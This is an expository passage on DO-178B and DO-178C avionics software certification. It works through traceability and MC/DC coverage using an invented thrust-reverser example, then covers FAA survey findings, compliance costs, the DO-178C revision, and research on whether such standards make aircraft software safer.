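A jet engine's thrust reverser redirects exhaust forwards to help slow the aircraft after landing. If it deployed in flight, it could destroy the aircraft, so the software that controls it belongs at Level A. The following example is invented and much simpler than a real system. It uses a switch on each main landing gear that closes when the aircraft's weight is on the wheels, and a lever that the pilot pulls to select reverse thrust.

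| Record | Content | Traces up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System requirement S7 | Give the pilot reverse thrust on the ground and never in flight | |
| High-level requirement H12 | Deploy the reversers when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust, and at no other time | S7 |
| High-level requirement H13 | Warn the pilots if a reverser unlocks in flight | S7 |
| Low-level requirement L31 | Set `Deploy` to true if `Left_On_Ground`, `Right_On_Ground` and `Lever_Aft` are all true, and otherwise to false | H12 |
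| Low-level requirement L32 | Change `Left_On_Ground` or `Right_On_Ground` only after three identical readings from its switch | None (derived) |
| Source code, line 1 | `Deploy := Left_On_Ground and Right_On_Ground and Lever_Aft;` | L31 |
| Source code, line 2 | `if Workshop_Mode then Deploy := True; end if;` | None |
| Object code | Load `Left_On_Ground`; combine with `Right_On_Ground`; combine with `Lever_Aft`; store in `Deploy` | Line 1 |
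| Tests 1 to 4 | Set the two switches and the lever, and check `Deploy` | L31 |

To keep the table short, it leaves out the code and tests for L32 and the object code for line 2.

H12 describes what the software must do as seen from outside, and L31 is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without asking questions. In going from H12 to L31, somebody decided what "on the ground" means. Here it requires both switches, so if the aircraft lands on one wheel in a crosswind, the pilot must wait for the other to touch down. Hayhurst and colleagues include an exercise in which the software also accepts a valid airspeed below 40 knots as evidence of being on the ground. Neither a programmer nor a tester can tell which definition is right by reading the code, so someone has to review the link between H12 and L31 as well as record it.

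One high-level requirement may need several low-level ones, and one low-level requirement may serve several above it. In the interview *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (Electronic Design, 2014), Romanski, who heads a firm that verifies flight software, says designated engineering representatives kept asking his staff to explain such links, so the firm began attaching a written commentary wherever a link was not obvious. For L31, the commentary might be that the designers require both switches because one could stick. The firm reviews each commentary and gives it a version number, as it does with the requirements.

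Like the earlier matrix for the cabin temperature, the table has a gap in each direction. Nothing in the right-hand column refers to H13, so nobody has designed, written or tested the warning. Line 2 of the code matches no requirement. Perhaps a programmer added it so that mechanics could open the reversers in the workshop and then forgot to remove it. If `Workshop_Mode` became true in flight, the reversers would deploy.

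The Level D objectives include testing against every high-level requirement, so someone should notice that H13 has no test. But they do not include checking the code or measuring how much of it the tests exercise, so line 2 could easily remain in the code.

L32 also has no requirement above it, which is acceptable because it is a derived requirement. The contacts in a switch can bounce as it closes, so the designers decided to ignore any reading that does not repeat. They could not have found this rule in S7 or H12, because it comes from their choice of switch. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, almost any sizable program contains details like this that nobody could work out from its top-level requirements. If the designers don't write them down, no test will cover them.

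Derived requirements can still affect safety, so DO-178B requires developers to pass them back to the people who analysed the aircraft. Suppose the software reads each switch 50 times a second. Three readings take 0.06 seconds, and an aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 4 metres in that time. If a cautious designer asked for 50 identical readings, the aircraft would travel about 72 metres before the reversers could start to open. The designer may not know whether the runway is long enough for that.

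The object code in the table is easy to trace because its four steps match the parts of line 1. Compilers also add instructions that correspond to no source statement, such as Ada's range checks. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests that run every source statement may run 75 percent or less of the object code.

Developers of Level A software must therefore find any object code that they can't trace directly to a source statement and verify that it is correct. The rule covers only that code, though many people reportedly believe that developers must then repeat their whole coverage analysis on the object code. As a result, the run-time checks that make Ada safer also create extra work at Level A, where safety matters most.

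### Four tests instead of eight

Under DO-178B, testers can stop when the tests cover every requirement and exercise enough of the code. For Level A, the measure of code coverage is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single statement that can be true or false, such as `Lever_Aft`. A decision is the whole expression that combines conditions with words like "and" and "or". For MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay the same.

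The interlock has three conditions, so there are eight combinations of true and false. Four of them are enough:

| Test | `Left_On_Ground` | `Right_On_Ground` | `Lever_Aft` | `Deploy` should be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | True | True | True | True |
| 2 | False | True | True | False |
| 3 | True | False | True | False |
| 4 | True | True | False | False |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left switch, and the outcome changes, so the left switch must have caused the change. Comparing test 1 with test 3 shows the same for the right switch, and comparing it with test 4 does so for the lever. The other four combinations would add little, because each has at least two false conditions and one is enough to keep `Deploy` false.

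The lower levels require less testing. Test 1 alone runs line 1 of the code, which is enough for statement coverage at Level C. Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes, which is enough for decision coverage at Level B. But suppose the programmer had forgotten the right switch and the lever, and written only `Deploy := Left_On_Ground;`. A faulty left switch would then be enough to deploy the reversers in flight. This program would pass tests 1 and 2 but fail tests 3 and 4.

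Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* independent conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With ten conditions that is 11 tests against 1,024, and with 36 it is 37 against about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, explained that the method was meant to keep many of the benefits of testing every combination without needing so many tests. Holloway traces MC/DC to three aircraft programmes whose engineers had borrowed a way of testing hardware logic. The DO-178B committee had wanted to explore every logical expression in Level A software fully, but settled for MC/DC because testing every combination was impractical.

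Decisions with 36 conditions exist but are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count by Chilenski, of Boeing, of the logical expressions in the Ada software of five Level A units from two aircraft models in 1995. Of 20,256 expressions, 81 percent had only one condition, so testing the decision both ways already achieves MC/DC for them. Only 296 had six or more conditions, and two had at least 36. The additional testing at Level A is therefore needed for only about a fifth of the expressions, though these are presumably where programmers are most likely to make mistakes.

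Tests that satisfy MC/DC can still miss errors. If a requirement says that something should happen at or below 5,000 feet, one test at 30,000 feet and another far below the limit are enough for MC/DC, but both would also pass if the programmer had typed 500. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at the limit and just on either side of it, which MC/DC does not require.

The amount of testing also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. Take the single line `E := (B or C) and D;`. A programmer can split it in two:

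```
A := B or C;
E := A and D;
```

The program does the same thing, but three tests now achieve MC/DC for each line separately, and those three would not be enough for the original line. Shorter lines are easier to read, so this may be good practice anyway, but it also lets a team reduce its testing without making its software any simpler.

### Finding code that nobody asked for

DO-178B requires testers to write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise.

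Tests can be written from the code, even automatically, but Romanski warns in the Electronic Design interview that such tests check what the code does, not what it is supposed to do. Suppose the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the two switches. A tester working from the code would expect `Deploy` to be true with only the left wheel down, and the test would pass. A tester working from L31 would expect false, and the test would fail. Tests written from the code also can't reveal the missing warning in H13, because there is no code for that warning.

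Tests written from the requirements have the opposite weakness, in that they may never touch code that nobody asked for. The measurement is there to find it. Tests 1 to 4 come from L31, which does not mention `Workshop_Mode`, so it stays false throughout. The tests run line 1 but never reach the instruction inside line 2. The coverage report shows that instruction as unexecuted, and someone has to explain why. Brosgol and Comar list the possible explanations and what to do about each:

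- The code is wanted, but nobody wrote a requirement for it, so the team adds one.
- The requirement exists, but no test covers it, so the team adds a test.
- The code serves no purpose, so the team removes it.
- The code is there deliberately but switched off on this aircraft, so the team shows that it cannot run.

Any new test has to come from a requirement, so the team can't just add one that sets `Workshop_Mode` to true, even though that would bring coverage up to 100 percent. If the team decides that mechanics need the workshop mode, it has to write a requirement for it, which gives the safety engineers a chance to ask what would prevent the mode from switching on in flight.

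A programmer could have added the same feature in a way that is harder to detect:

```
Deploy := (Left_On_Ground and Right_On_Ground and Lever_Aft)
          or Workshop_Mode;
```

Tests 1 to 4 run this statement and produce both outcomes, so they meet the coverage requirements for Levels C and B. They don't meet the requirement for Level A, because none of them shows that `Workshop_Mode` can change the result. This is probably the best argument for the extra effort of MC/DC, which is otherwise easy to mistake for a demand for more tests.

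The measurement can also expose ordinary mistakes that testing misses. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is `A and (B xor C)`, where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer types `B and (B xor C)`. Four tests written from the requirement all pass, but they do not achieve MC/DC on the faulty code, as they would have on the correct code. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should then notice the wrong letter.

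Rushby also points out that tests written from the requirements can exercise every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. That is why L31 is so similar to line 1. Stating the same logic twice adds to the cost of compliance, but it gives a reviewer something to compare the code with.

Coverage measurement can't find unrequested code that runs every time. If line 3 of the program were `Cabin_Lights := False;`, all four tests would execute it, and the report would show full coverage. The tests would also pass, because they check only `Deploy`. RTCA's clarification formally closes this gap by counting code as exercised only if somebody has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. In practice, a reviewer has to read line 3, look for its requirement and notice that there isn't one.

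## 1992 to 2013: what compliance cost, and the revision to DO-178C

By the late 1990s manufacturers were telling the FAA that getting software approved took too much time and money, and that some of the work added little or no value. Few of them published figures to support this. The FAA asked five outside experts to investigate: two professors, two independent designated engineering representatives, and Kelly Hayhurst of NASA, the first author of the later tutorial on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The FAA kept its own staff and the manufacturers off the team.

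After two workshops that produced more than 200 complaints, the team surveyed people who had worked under DO-178B. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports that 416 people from more than 70 American companies registered and 292 sent usable answers. There was no public list of people who wrote flight software, so the team could not sample at random, and each company registered its own participants. Three-quarters worked for suppliers of airborne equipment. Most had completed five or fewer DO-178B projects. Their answers are opinions, though mostly from experienced people.

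### What engineers said they would keep

| Activity | Called the cost substantial or worse | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do as much, or almost, without the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Checks by someone other than the author | 48% | 82% | 59% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 57% to 79%, depending on the objective | 73% |
| Checking software tools before relying on them | 40% | No figure | Under 37% |
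| MC/DC (people with Level A experience) | About 75% | 48% | 24% |

More than half of the respondents found traceability expensive, but two-thirds would have kept most of it. Arkley's developers in the defence industry had seen no benefit in recording links. The aviation engineers apparently did, since 99 percent used them to check that the software covered every requirement, 91 percent to decide which tests to repeat after a change, and 81 percent to work out what a change would affect. Even among the 23 percent who said they traced only for certification, all but two people used the links for at least one of these purposes.

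The 66 percent figure is probably still too high as a forecast of what firms would do without the rule, because the respondents already had a working system and many of them would not have controlled the budget for keeping it.

The survey also found a serious weakness in the traceability links. Only 9 percent of respondents handled derived requirements exactly as DO-178B prescribes, by identifying them and passing them to the safety engineers. Another 40 percent linked each derived requirement to an existing, somewhat related higher-level requirement, and 21 percent wrote a placeholder for the link to point to.

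In the thrust reverser example, L32 required the software to ignore a landing-gear switch until three readings agreed. If a developer links L32 to H12, the requirement for deploying the reversers, the table has no gap, but L32 no longer looks like a derived requirement. The safety engineers may then never hear about the delay it causes. This matters because 23 percent of respondents said a derived requirement had led to a safety-related change in a system's design.

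About 28 percent had worked on a system whose software complied with DO-178B but still caused an error serious enough for a service bulletin or a regulator's airworthiness directive. They named 146 causes, of which 69 were in the requirements, 32 in the design and 35 in the code. These counts fit Rushby's view that requirements are the main source of trouble, although they rely on people's recollections.

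### Different offices, different answers

DO-178B leaves the choice of method to the developer, so an FAA engineer has to judge whether each firm's method is good enough. Only 77 respondents had dealt with their main FAA certification office enough to rate it. Of these, 52 had also worked with other offices, and 39 of those had received conflicting guidance, interpretations or procedures from different offices in the previous three years. Most of the 39 said the conflict had caused major extra costs.

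Half of the 77 respondents said their FAA office had gone back on a verbal agreement, and a fifth said it had gone back on a written one. They most often attributed this to changes in FAA staff. Respondents who used several offices did so mostly because their customers were in different regions. The survey therefore didn't support the suspicion, held by some people at the workshops, that applicants were shopping around for a lenient office.

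The Defense Department's Ada rule had many faults, but the compiler's checks did not depend on who ran them. Any validated compiler would reject a comparison of feet with metres if the program declared them as separate types. A rule that specifies results, such as DO-178B, needs skilled people to apply it, and Hayhurst and colleagues concluded that the FAA had too few people who knew enough about software.

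Applicants caused some of the trouble. When the team asked for examples of offices demanding more data than the rules allowed, more than half of the examples involved data an office was entitled to see. But 55 percent of respondents had been made to update documents near the end of a project when the changes had no effect on safety or maintenance, and most of them said this delayed approval.

### What MC/DC found

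The engineers complained most about MC/DC. Nearly four in five of those with Level A experience called it moderately or extremely difficult. About a third measured coverage separately from their requirements-based tests, which defeats much of the purpose of measuring it. Thirteen said they did not perform MC/DC on either source code or object code, although Level A requires it.

When asked how often MC/DC found errors, 12 percent of respondents said never, 59 percent rarely, 25 percent occasionally and 4 percent frequently. Of the 116 who had found any, 21 said that some of the errors were safety-critical. Two of the 21 may have been describing the same error, but the answers still contradict the common claim that MC/DC never finds anything dangerous.

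Tracing source code to object code also turned up errors. Of the respondents with Level A experience, 57 percent did this tracing. Three-quarters of them had to do extra verification as a result. Of that group, 41 percent found further errors, and half of those who found them said the errors were safety-related. Together, these shares imply that about 9 percent of respondents with Level A experience found errors they considered safety-related this way.

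Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a member of the survey team, then helped evaluate the method on a real program. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, tested about 6,000 lines of C that kept a small scientific satellite pointing in the right direction. They first wrote tests from the specification, as DO-178B prescribes, then measured coverage and added tests until they achieved MC/DC. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time.

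This work uncovered errors that the first round had missed. One concerned the satellite's four solar panels, which were folded for launch. An early version of the program recorded their state as 0 for folded and 1 for deployed. The engineers later decided to monitor each panel separately, with one binary digit for each, so four deployed panels gave 1111, which is 15. Several parts of the code still looked like this:

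```
if (paddles_deployed == 1)
   /* use figures for deployed panels */
else
   /* use figures for folded panels */
```

With all the panels out, the value was 15, not 1, so the program calculated the satellite's movements as if the panels were folded. The two sets of figures were so similar that the simulated satellite behaved almost normally, and the specification-based tests passed. The coverage measurement showed that the upper branch never ran, which led the testers to the mistake.

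Much of the other unexercised code dealt with equipment failures, which had never happened in the first round of tests. When a new test supplied an invalid magnetometer reading, the code meant to handle it crashed the program.

These findings support measuring coverage, but they give less support for requiring MC/DC at Level A instead of a simpler method. Checking that each decision had evaluated to both true and false would also have exposed the solar panel error. Dupuy and Leveson found one problem that only MC/DC revealed, and it would have caused no damage. They argue that the simpler method caught the panel error by luck, because it would have missed the same error in a similar expression with "and" in place of "or". Their point is fair, but it is weak evidence for the most expensive requirement in the guidelines.

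On this satellite, MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than the simpler coverage, because only 11 percent of the decisions had more than one condition. The programmers had kept decisions short by nesting one `if` statement inside another. This makes MC/DC easier to achieve, but Dupuy and Leveson warn that it also makes code harder to read and easier to get wrong. Their first round of tests had found a mistake in this kind of logic.

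The results may not carry over to airliners. The satellite's specification left out several features of the program, such as a check for impossible voltage readings. Under DO-178B, developers would have had to write low-level requirements and tests for these features, so measuring coverage would probably have found less.

### What a line of code costs

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, published an estimate of certification costs with ranges for how many lines of code developers complete per day at each software level. The table converts these into costs for a 100,000-line program, assuming that the ranges are per person and that an engineer costs an illustrative $600 a day, including overheads.

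| Software level | Lines per day (Eurocontrol) | Cost per line | Cost of 100,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 to 12 | $50 to $200 | $5 million to $20 million |
| B | 8 to 20 | $30 to $75 | $3 million to $7.5 million |
| C | 15 to 40 | $15 to $40 | $1.5 million to $4 million |
| D | 25 to 64 | $9 to $24 | $0.9 million to $2.4 million |

Moving from Level B to Level A multiplies the cost by 1.7 to 2.7, although DO-178B adds only one objective. The extra money presumably pays for MC/DC and for having more of the work checked by someone other than its author. Some of it would be necessary even without the standard, since Level A programs tend to do harder things, such as controlling an engine.

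These figures also cover the whole cost of developing the software, not just the part that DO-178B adds. By comparison, Reifer's private data put military embedded software at $150 to $175 a line in the 1990s. On that evidence, Level A software is expensive, but not far more so than similar software.

Vendors publish estimates of the added cost, but they have products or services to sell. Synopsys' *Coverity Risk Mitigation for DO-178C*, a brochure for a code-checking tool, puts certification at $25 to $100 a line, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines, and says that scrutiny of the most critical code can double this. At the brochure's rate of one test procedure for every two to four requirements, a project it mentions with about 1,300 requirements needed between 325 and 650 procedures, each of which had to be written and reviewed. AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, from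 a consultancy, calls the expense "a popular myth" but concedes that compliance is not cheap.

A figure per line doesn't capture every cost of compliance. To change one word in the approved code for the thrust reverser, someone has to revise the requirement, someone else has to review it, and the team must repeat the affected tests, measure coverage again and archive the evidence. Most of this work is the same for one word as for fifty lines, so the firm has good reason to save up small improvements or leave the code alone. This follows from how the rule works, but Hayhurst and colleagues give no figure for how often it happens.

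Some evidence suggests that small firms and newcomers pay more to comply. Respondents from companies with many approvals a year reported lower quality assurance costs than those from companies with few, probably because the same staff and procedures served several projects. The reported cost of independent checking also fell with experience of DO-178B. A firm with one product has to cover the cost of learning and following the system from that product's sales.

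The survey team also concluded that the FAA was not keeping up with software technology, and that this delayed methods that could save money. DO-178B mentioned mathematical proof, for example, as an alternative method, but according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, there was no agreement on how it fitted in with the other objectives. A firm that proved its code correct could not be sure that the FAA would let it skip the matching tests.

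### "Don't raise the bar, don't lower the bar"

In December 2004, RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to update DO-178B. The committee first met in March 2005 and planned to finish in 2008, but finished in November 2011. Cofer (2012), of the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, gives an insider's description in a presentation titled *DO-178C*. Anyone interested enough to attend could take part, and members counted a text as agreed once everybody could say "I can live with it". He sums up the strategy as "Don't raise the bar" and "Don't lower the bar".

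The committee's instructions required members to keep the objectives, keep them independent of any particular technology, change as little of the text as possible and consider the economic effects. According to AdaCore, members had some early discussion of requiring a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe. They decided against it because DO-178B had worked in practice and they saw no need for a radical change.

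Firms therefore kept the procedures they had already paid for. DO-178C still did not state the intent of most of its objectives. Holloway notes that the committee instead put a section of rationale in a companion document.

DO-178C appeared in December 2011 and regulators recognised it in 2013. Firms did not have to abandon their DO-178B processes immediately. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), the circular that accepts DO-178C, still gave guidance on using them.

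By Holloway's count, DO-178C raised the number of objectives from 66 to 71 for Level A, from 65 to 69 for Level B and from 57 to 63 for Level C. Some of the additions were not really new. Level A developers already had to verify object code that they could not trace to source code, but the tables of objectives, where many people looked first, did not include this requirement until DO-178C.

*DO-178B and DO-178C Differences*, a summary by the consultancy Patmos, lists two new objectives for parameter data items, which are files of settings that change what a program does without changing its code. In the thrust reverser, a designer might keep the required number of identical switch readings in such a file. Somebody could then change 3 to 50 and delay the reversers by almost a second without changing any source code, and every line would still trace to its requirement. DO-178C requires developers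 to check the file against the low-level requirements and to show that their verification covers its contents.

### Trace data, and what tools can check

DO-178B already expected developers to trace their software. DO-178C treats the links as a separate record, called trace data, and states explicitly that they run both ways. Slides by the consultancy ACG describe this as a clarification that should normally not affect anyone who had understood DO-178B correctly.

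The traceability links a team must keep still depend on the software level. According to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, Level D requires links only to the high-level requirements, Level C and above require them to the source code, and Level A also requires them to the object code.

Software can do much of the clerical work. A team keeps its requirements in a database, and a tool compares them with the code and tests and lists the gaps. An engineer still has to decide what each gap means. If a requirement has no code, the programmer may have forgotten to link the code, forgotten to write it, or been right to ignore a requirement that nobody needs. The tool also won't list derived requirements that developers linked to something vaguely similar, because it lists only missing links.

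A tool can also make mistakes of its own, so DO-178C came with a separate document, DO-330, on when developers may trust one. AdaCore sets out its three categories:

- A tool whose output becomes part of the flight software, such as a program that writes code, could put an error into the aircraft.
- A tool that only checks things could miss an error.
- A checking tool could also miss an error after the team has used its results to justify dropping some other safeguard.

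DO-178B had no separate category for the last case. A team might use a tool to show that no procedure ever calls itself, then remove the run-time checks that would catch a program running out of memory for its calls. A mistake by the tool could then do more harm, so the developers have to do more to show that it works. The requirements also rise with the level of the software, and at the highest level, qualifying a tool takes roughly as much work as certifying Level A software.

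### Models, objects and proofs

The committee's three other new documents, called supplements, adapt DO-178C to ways of working that had matured since 1992.

The first supplement deals with models. Engineers increasingly drew a program as a diagram and let a tool generate the source code from it. The diagram may then itself be the low-level requirement, and it's no longer obvious what should trace to what, or what coverage means for a diagram. The supplement sets out the objectives for traceability and coverage in these projects.

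The second covers object-oriented languages such as C++, in which one line of source code can run different instructions depending on the data. Suppose a program has a general type called `Reverser` and a special version for each engine. The line `R.Deploy` then runs the code for whichever version `R` is, and a reader can't tell which from that line alone. The supplement adds an objective for showing that each special version can safely stand in for the general one, so that a programmer who writes `R.Deploy` can rely on the behavior specified for the general type.

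The third supplement allows mathematical proof to replace some tests. Coverage measurement finds unrequested code by showing that the tests never ran it, but a proof doesn't run the program. An engineer could prove that `Deploy` is never true in flight without learning that another line switches off the cabin lights. A team that replaces its unit tests with proofs must therefore show by other means that its requirements are complete and that the program contains no dead code or unexpected data flows.

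Cofer describes a trial of this approach on software that manages the windows on a cockpit display. The engineers drew the low-level requirements as models and translated the high-level requirements from English "shall" sentences into mathematical notation. A model checker then looked for any state of the model that broke a requirement. It checked 563 properties across five parts of the software and found 98 errors. One part had about 10³⁷ possible states, far more than anyone could test. The team generated the source code automatically from the models and tested it in the conventional way.

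The presentation doesn't say how many of the 98 errors ordinary reviews and tests would have caught. But in the trial a machine checked whether low-level requirements satisfied the ones above them, a judgement that DO-178B had left to people. Independent reviewers still had to check that each mathematical statement meant the same thing as its English original.

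## 1992 to 2026: whether traced software was better, and what other industries did unasked

The aviation industry could defend the cost of DO-178 by pointing to its accident record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had not blamed any crash in passenger service on a software error, at least where airlines and air traffic control met North American and Western European standards. He also credited software with preventing crashes. Half of all aviation deaths once occurred when disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground or a mountain. Warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map have largely ended these accidents, and these systems require software.

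Rushby made this claim before software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, so it now needs qualification. It also covered only crashes. He knew of one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents in which software had played a part, and he found some of the flaws so bad that he wondered how they had got past DO-178B.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks for any one type of aircraft. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in a given number of hours, we can be 95 percent confident that it happens less than three times in that many hours on average. Rushby's example fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10 million hours before it retires. If its software never causes a crash, the crash rate is probably below three in 10 million hours, but that bound is 300 times the limit of one in a billion. The world's airliners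 together fly far more hours, but they run many different programs, and one program's good record is only indirect evidence about another.

### Other reasons aircraft might be safe

Rushby thought DO-178B did seem to work, but he listed other things that might explain the record. Investigators look for the causes of every accident and incident, and engineers use the lessons in later designs and guidelines. Airliners are fairly similar, and new generations come 10 or 20 years apart, so a committee that revises its guidelines about once a decade can keep up. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have done it for a long time. Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, so they are less likely to miss a problem between two systems. They also test the complete aircraft at length, although developers cannot count this testing towards the DO-178B objectives.

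Any of these could change while the guidelines stayed the same. Rushby worried that firms had begun outsourcing software to companies in countries with no tradition of safety culture, where the designated engineering representatives were outside consultants, not employees who knew the system. The manufacturers were also monitoring their suppliers less closely than before. If the good record came mostly from the habits of a few experienced companies, and not from DO-178B, it should get worse as the work moves elsewhere. But the software also became larger and more interconnected over the same period, so a worse record would be hard to interpret.

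Rushby concluded from accident and incident reports that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This would be expected if DO-178B was good at making code match its requirements, but it could also mean that the industry employs good programmers. Rushby thought the weak point was the step from the requirements for an aircraft system to the high-level requirements for its software.

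DO-178B already calls for traceability at that step. In the thrust reverser example, a trace links S7 (reverse thrust on the ground and never in flight) to H12, which states when the software must deploy the reversers. The link helps a reviewer find both statements, but someone still has to notice if H12 leaves out a situation that S7 covers.

### Why more checking might mean fewer failures

The regulations limit how often software may fail, while the DO-178 objectives are about whether it is correct. Rushby wanted to explain how meeting more objectives could make failures rarer. He used an idea he credited to Antonia Bertolino and Lorenzo Strigini, and to Bev Littlewood, which starts from the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never have a safety failure. An assessor who can't tell whether a program is perfect can still have some confidence that it is, and more thorough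 checking gives them reason to raise that confidence.

An assessor can then estimate the chance of failure by multiplying two numbers:

```
chance of failure  ≤  chance that the program is imperfect
                      × chance that it fails if it is imperfect
```

Perfect programs add nothing to the total because they never fail. In its simplest form, the formula applies to software that acts only when called on, such as a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and gives the chance of failure each time. Industries fill in the two numbers differently:

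| Approach | Chance of imperfection | Chance of failure if imperfect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear protection, usual practice | 1 (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear protection, with some credit for checking | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Aviation, if the one-in-a-billion limit holds | 1 in a billion | 1 (assumed) | 1 in a billion |
| Aviation, Rushby's own estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

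Nuclear regulators assume that the program has a fault and rely on testing. By the rule of thumb above, they need about 3,000 random tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If they accepted that modest checking leaves only a 1 in 10 chance of a fault, 300 would be enough.

Aviation instead assumes that an imperfect program will fail, so all of the assurance has to come from checking. For Level A software, this would mean that DO-178B leaves only a one in a billion chance of any dangerous fault. Rushby didn't believe this. The programs in known incidents had flown far less than a billion hours, so he guessed that recent software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Testing the whole aircraft plausibly limits an imperfect program's chance of failure to 1 in 1,000. Dividing his failure rate by that figure gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a program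 is imperfect. He admitted to taking shortcuts, such as treating a rate per hour as a chance per use.

This explains why more checking should help, but not why it should help as much as the regulations require. The limit for Level A is 100 times stricter than the limit for Level B, so if the other tests are equally good at both levels, the extra checking at Level A would have to make a dangerous fault about 100 times less likely. Nobody has measured whether it does, and it seems a lot to expect.

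The idea is useful for monitors, which are small separate programs that watch for a breach of a safety requirement. A monitor for the thrust reversers might make the other systems ignore any command to deploy them at cruising speed. If the main program gives a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, multiplying the two gives one undetected command in 100 million hours.

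Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs like this, because an unusual input may make both fail at once. But whether the monitor is perfect doesn't depend on which input arrives. A monitor can also be simple enough for a team to check very thoroughly. It could still raise a false alarm, though, and deprive a pilot of reverse thrust on a short runway.

### Writing out the missing argument

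Rushby wanted the guidelines to come with an explicit argument that meeting the objectives makes software safe enough. NASA researchers had the same idea and agreed with the FAA in 2012 to write out the argument implicit in DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon set it out as an assurance case, which connects a conclusion to evidence and gives a reason, called a warrant, why the evidence is enough.

At Level D, the argument mainly has to show that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. Showing the first depends on three objectives, so for H12 a developer would show that it complies with S7, is accurate and consistent, and traces to S7. The researchers found no explanation in DO-178C or its companion document of why these three are sufficient. They had decided not to guess, so their warrant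 asserts that the three are sufficient for Level D.

More objectives apply at the higher levels, again with no explanation of why each starts where it does. A Level C developer must also show that H12 is verifiable, meaning that someone could test or otherwise check it. A Level B developer must also show that H12 is compatible with the computer the software will run on. It is hard to see why a Level D developer does not have to show that a requirement can be checked.

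The DO-178C committee had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members broadly agreed on the objectives, but they agreed little on the reasons for them, and even less on why each objective belonged to a particular level. Some of the disagreements were intense. This perhaps happened because the guidelines were written by consensus, and people can accept the same sentence for quite different reasons. Holloway and Graydon suspected that these hidden differences also explain why applicants get different answers from different assessors.

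They also found that almost none of the activities DO-178C describes are part of the argument, because applicants may propose other ways to meet the objectives. The argument assumes that the records are complete, they found, but no objective directly requires developers to show that their requirements are complete. If the thrust reverser team had never written H13, the requirement to warn the pilots, a trace matrix would contain no empty row to reveal the omission.

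Holloway and Graydon thought that the main arguments seemed generally adequate, but that nobody could judge the supporting arguments without the details of a real project. They considered it feasible to replace the long list of objectives with a few broad properties. Later work by NASA and the FAA settled on intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that parts of a system that the requirements don't call for have no unacceptable effects. The stray `Workshop_Mode` line would fail this test because it could deploy the reversers in flight. DO-178C remains the usual route to approval.

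### An experiment without a plan

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway ask more broadly whether any standard for safety-critical software works. After a 2014 workshop on the subject, they concluded that little is known. They argue that relying on a standard without this knowledge amounts to an experiment, in which developers build the software and find out later whether it is safe. The experiment is unplanned because few people collect the right data.

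They are less impressed by the accident record than Rushby was. Careful developers may both follow a standard and build safe aircraft, in which case the standard gets credit for their care. Nobody has measured the correlation between following the standard and safety, and it would be difficult to measure because firms have worked under several versions of the standard and some assessors are said to be lenient. Several people at the workshop believed that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard. This fits the FAA's 1990s survey, in which two-thirds of engineers would have kept most or all of their tracing.

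If those participants were right, a standard mainly affects everyone else. It might teach weaker teams good habits or keep them out of the market. It might also give regulators a reason to refuse approval until a firm fixes something, in which case vague wording would do little harm as long as the assessors were good. The paper treats these as separate ways a standard can work, along with preventing known mistakes and reducing uncertainty about whether the software is safe. A study that measured only one could easily miss a benefit in another.

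Some tests would be fairly simple. The safety researcher John McDermid proposed testing whether standards work better at higher levels, which would bear on Rushby's puzzle. Another test is whether assessors interpret the same objective in the same way. The FAA's survey had already found that, for DO-178B, they often did not. Studies of defects need data that companies are reluctant to publish, for fear of helping competitors or inviting lawsuits. Graydon and Holloway suggest giving the data to a trusted intermediary who would anonymize it.

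### Trials with and without links

It is easier to test whether traceability links help people change a program. Mäder and Egyed tested this in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), a controlled experiment in which 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. The participants had links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on their programming skill.

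With links, people finished a task 24 percent faster on average and produced 50 percent more correct solutions. If 40 of 100 solutions were right without links, about 60 would be right with them. The effect is large, and the design supports a causal claim because the researchers decided who had links for which task.

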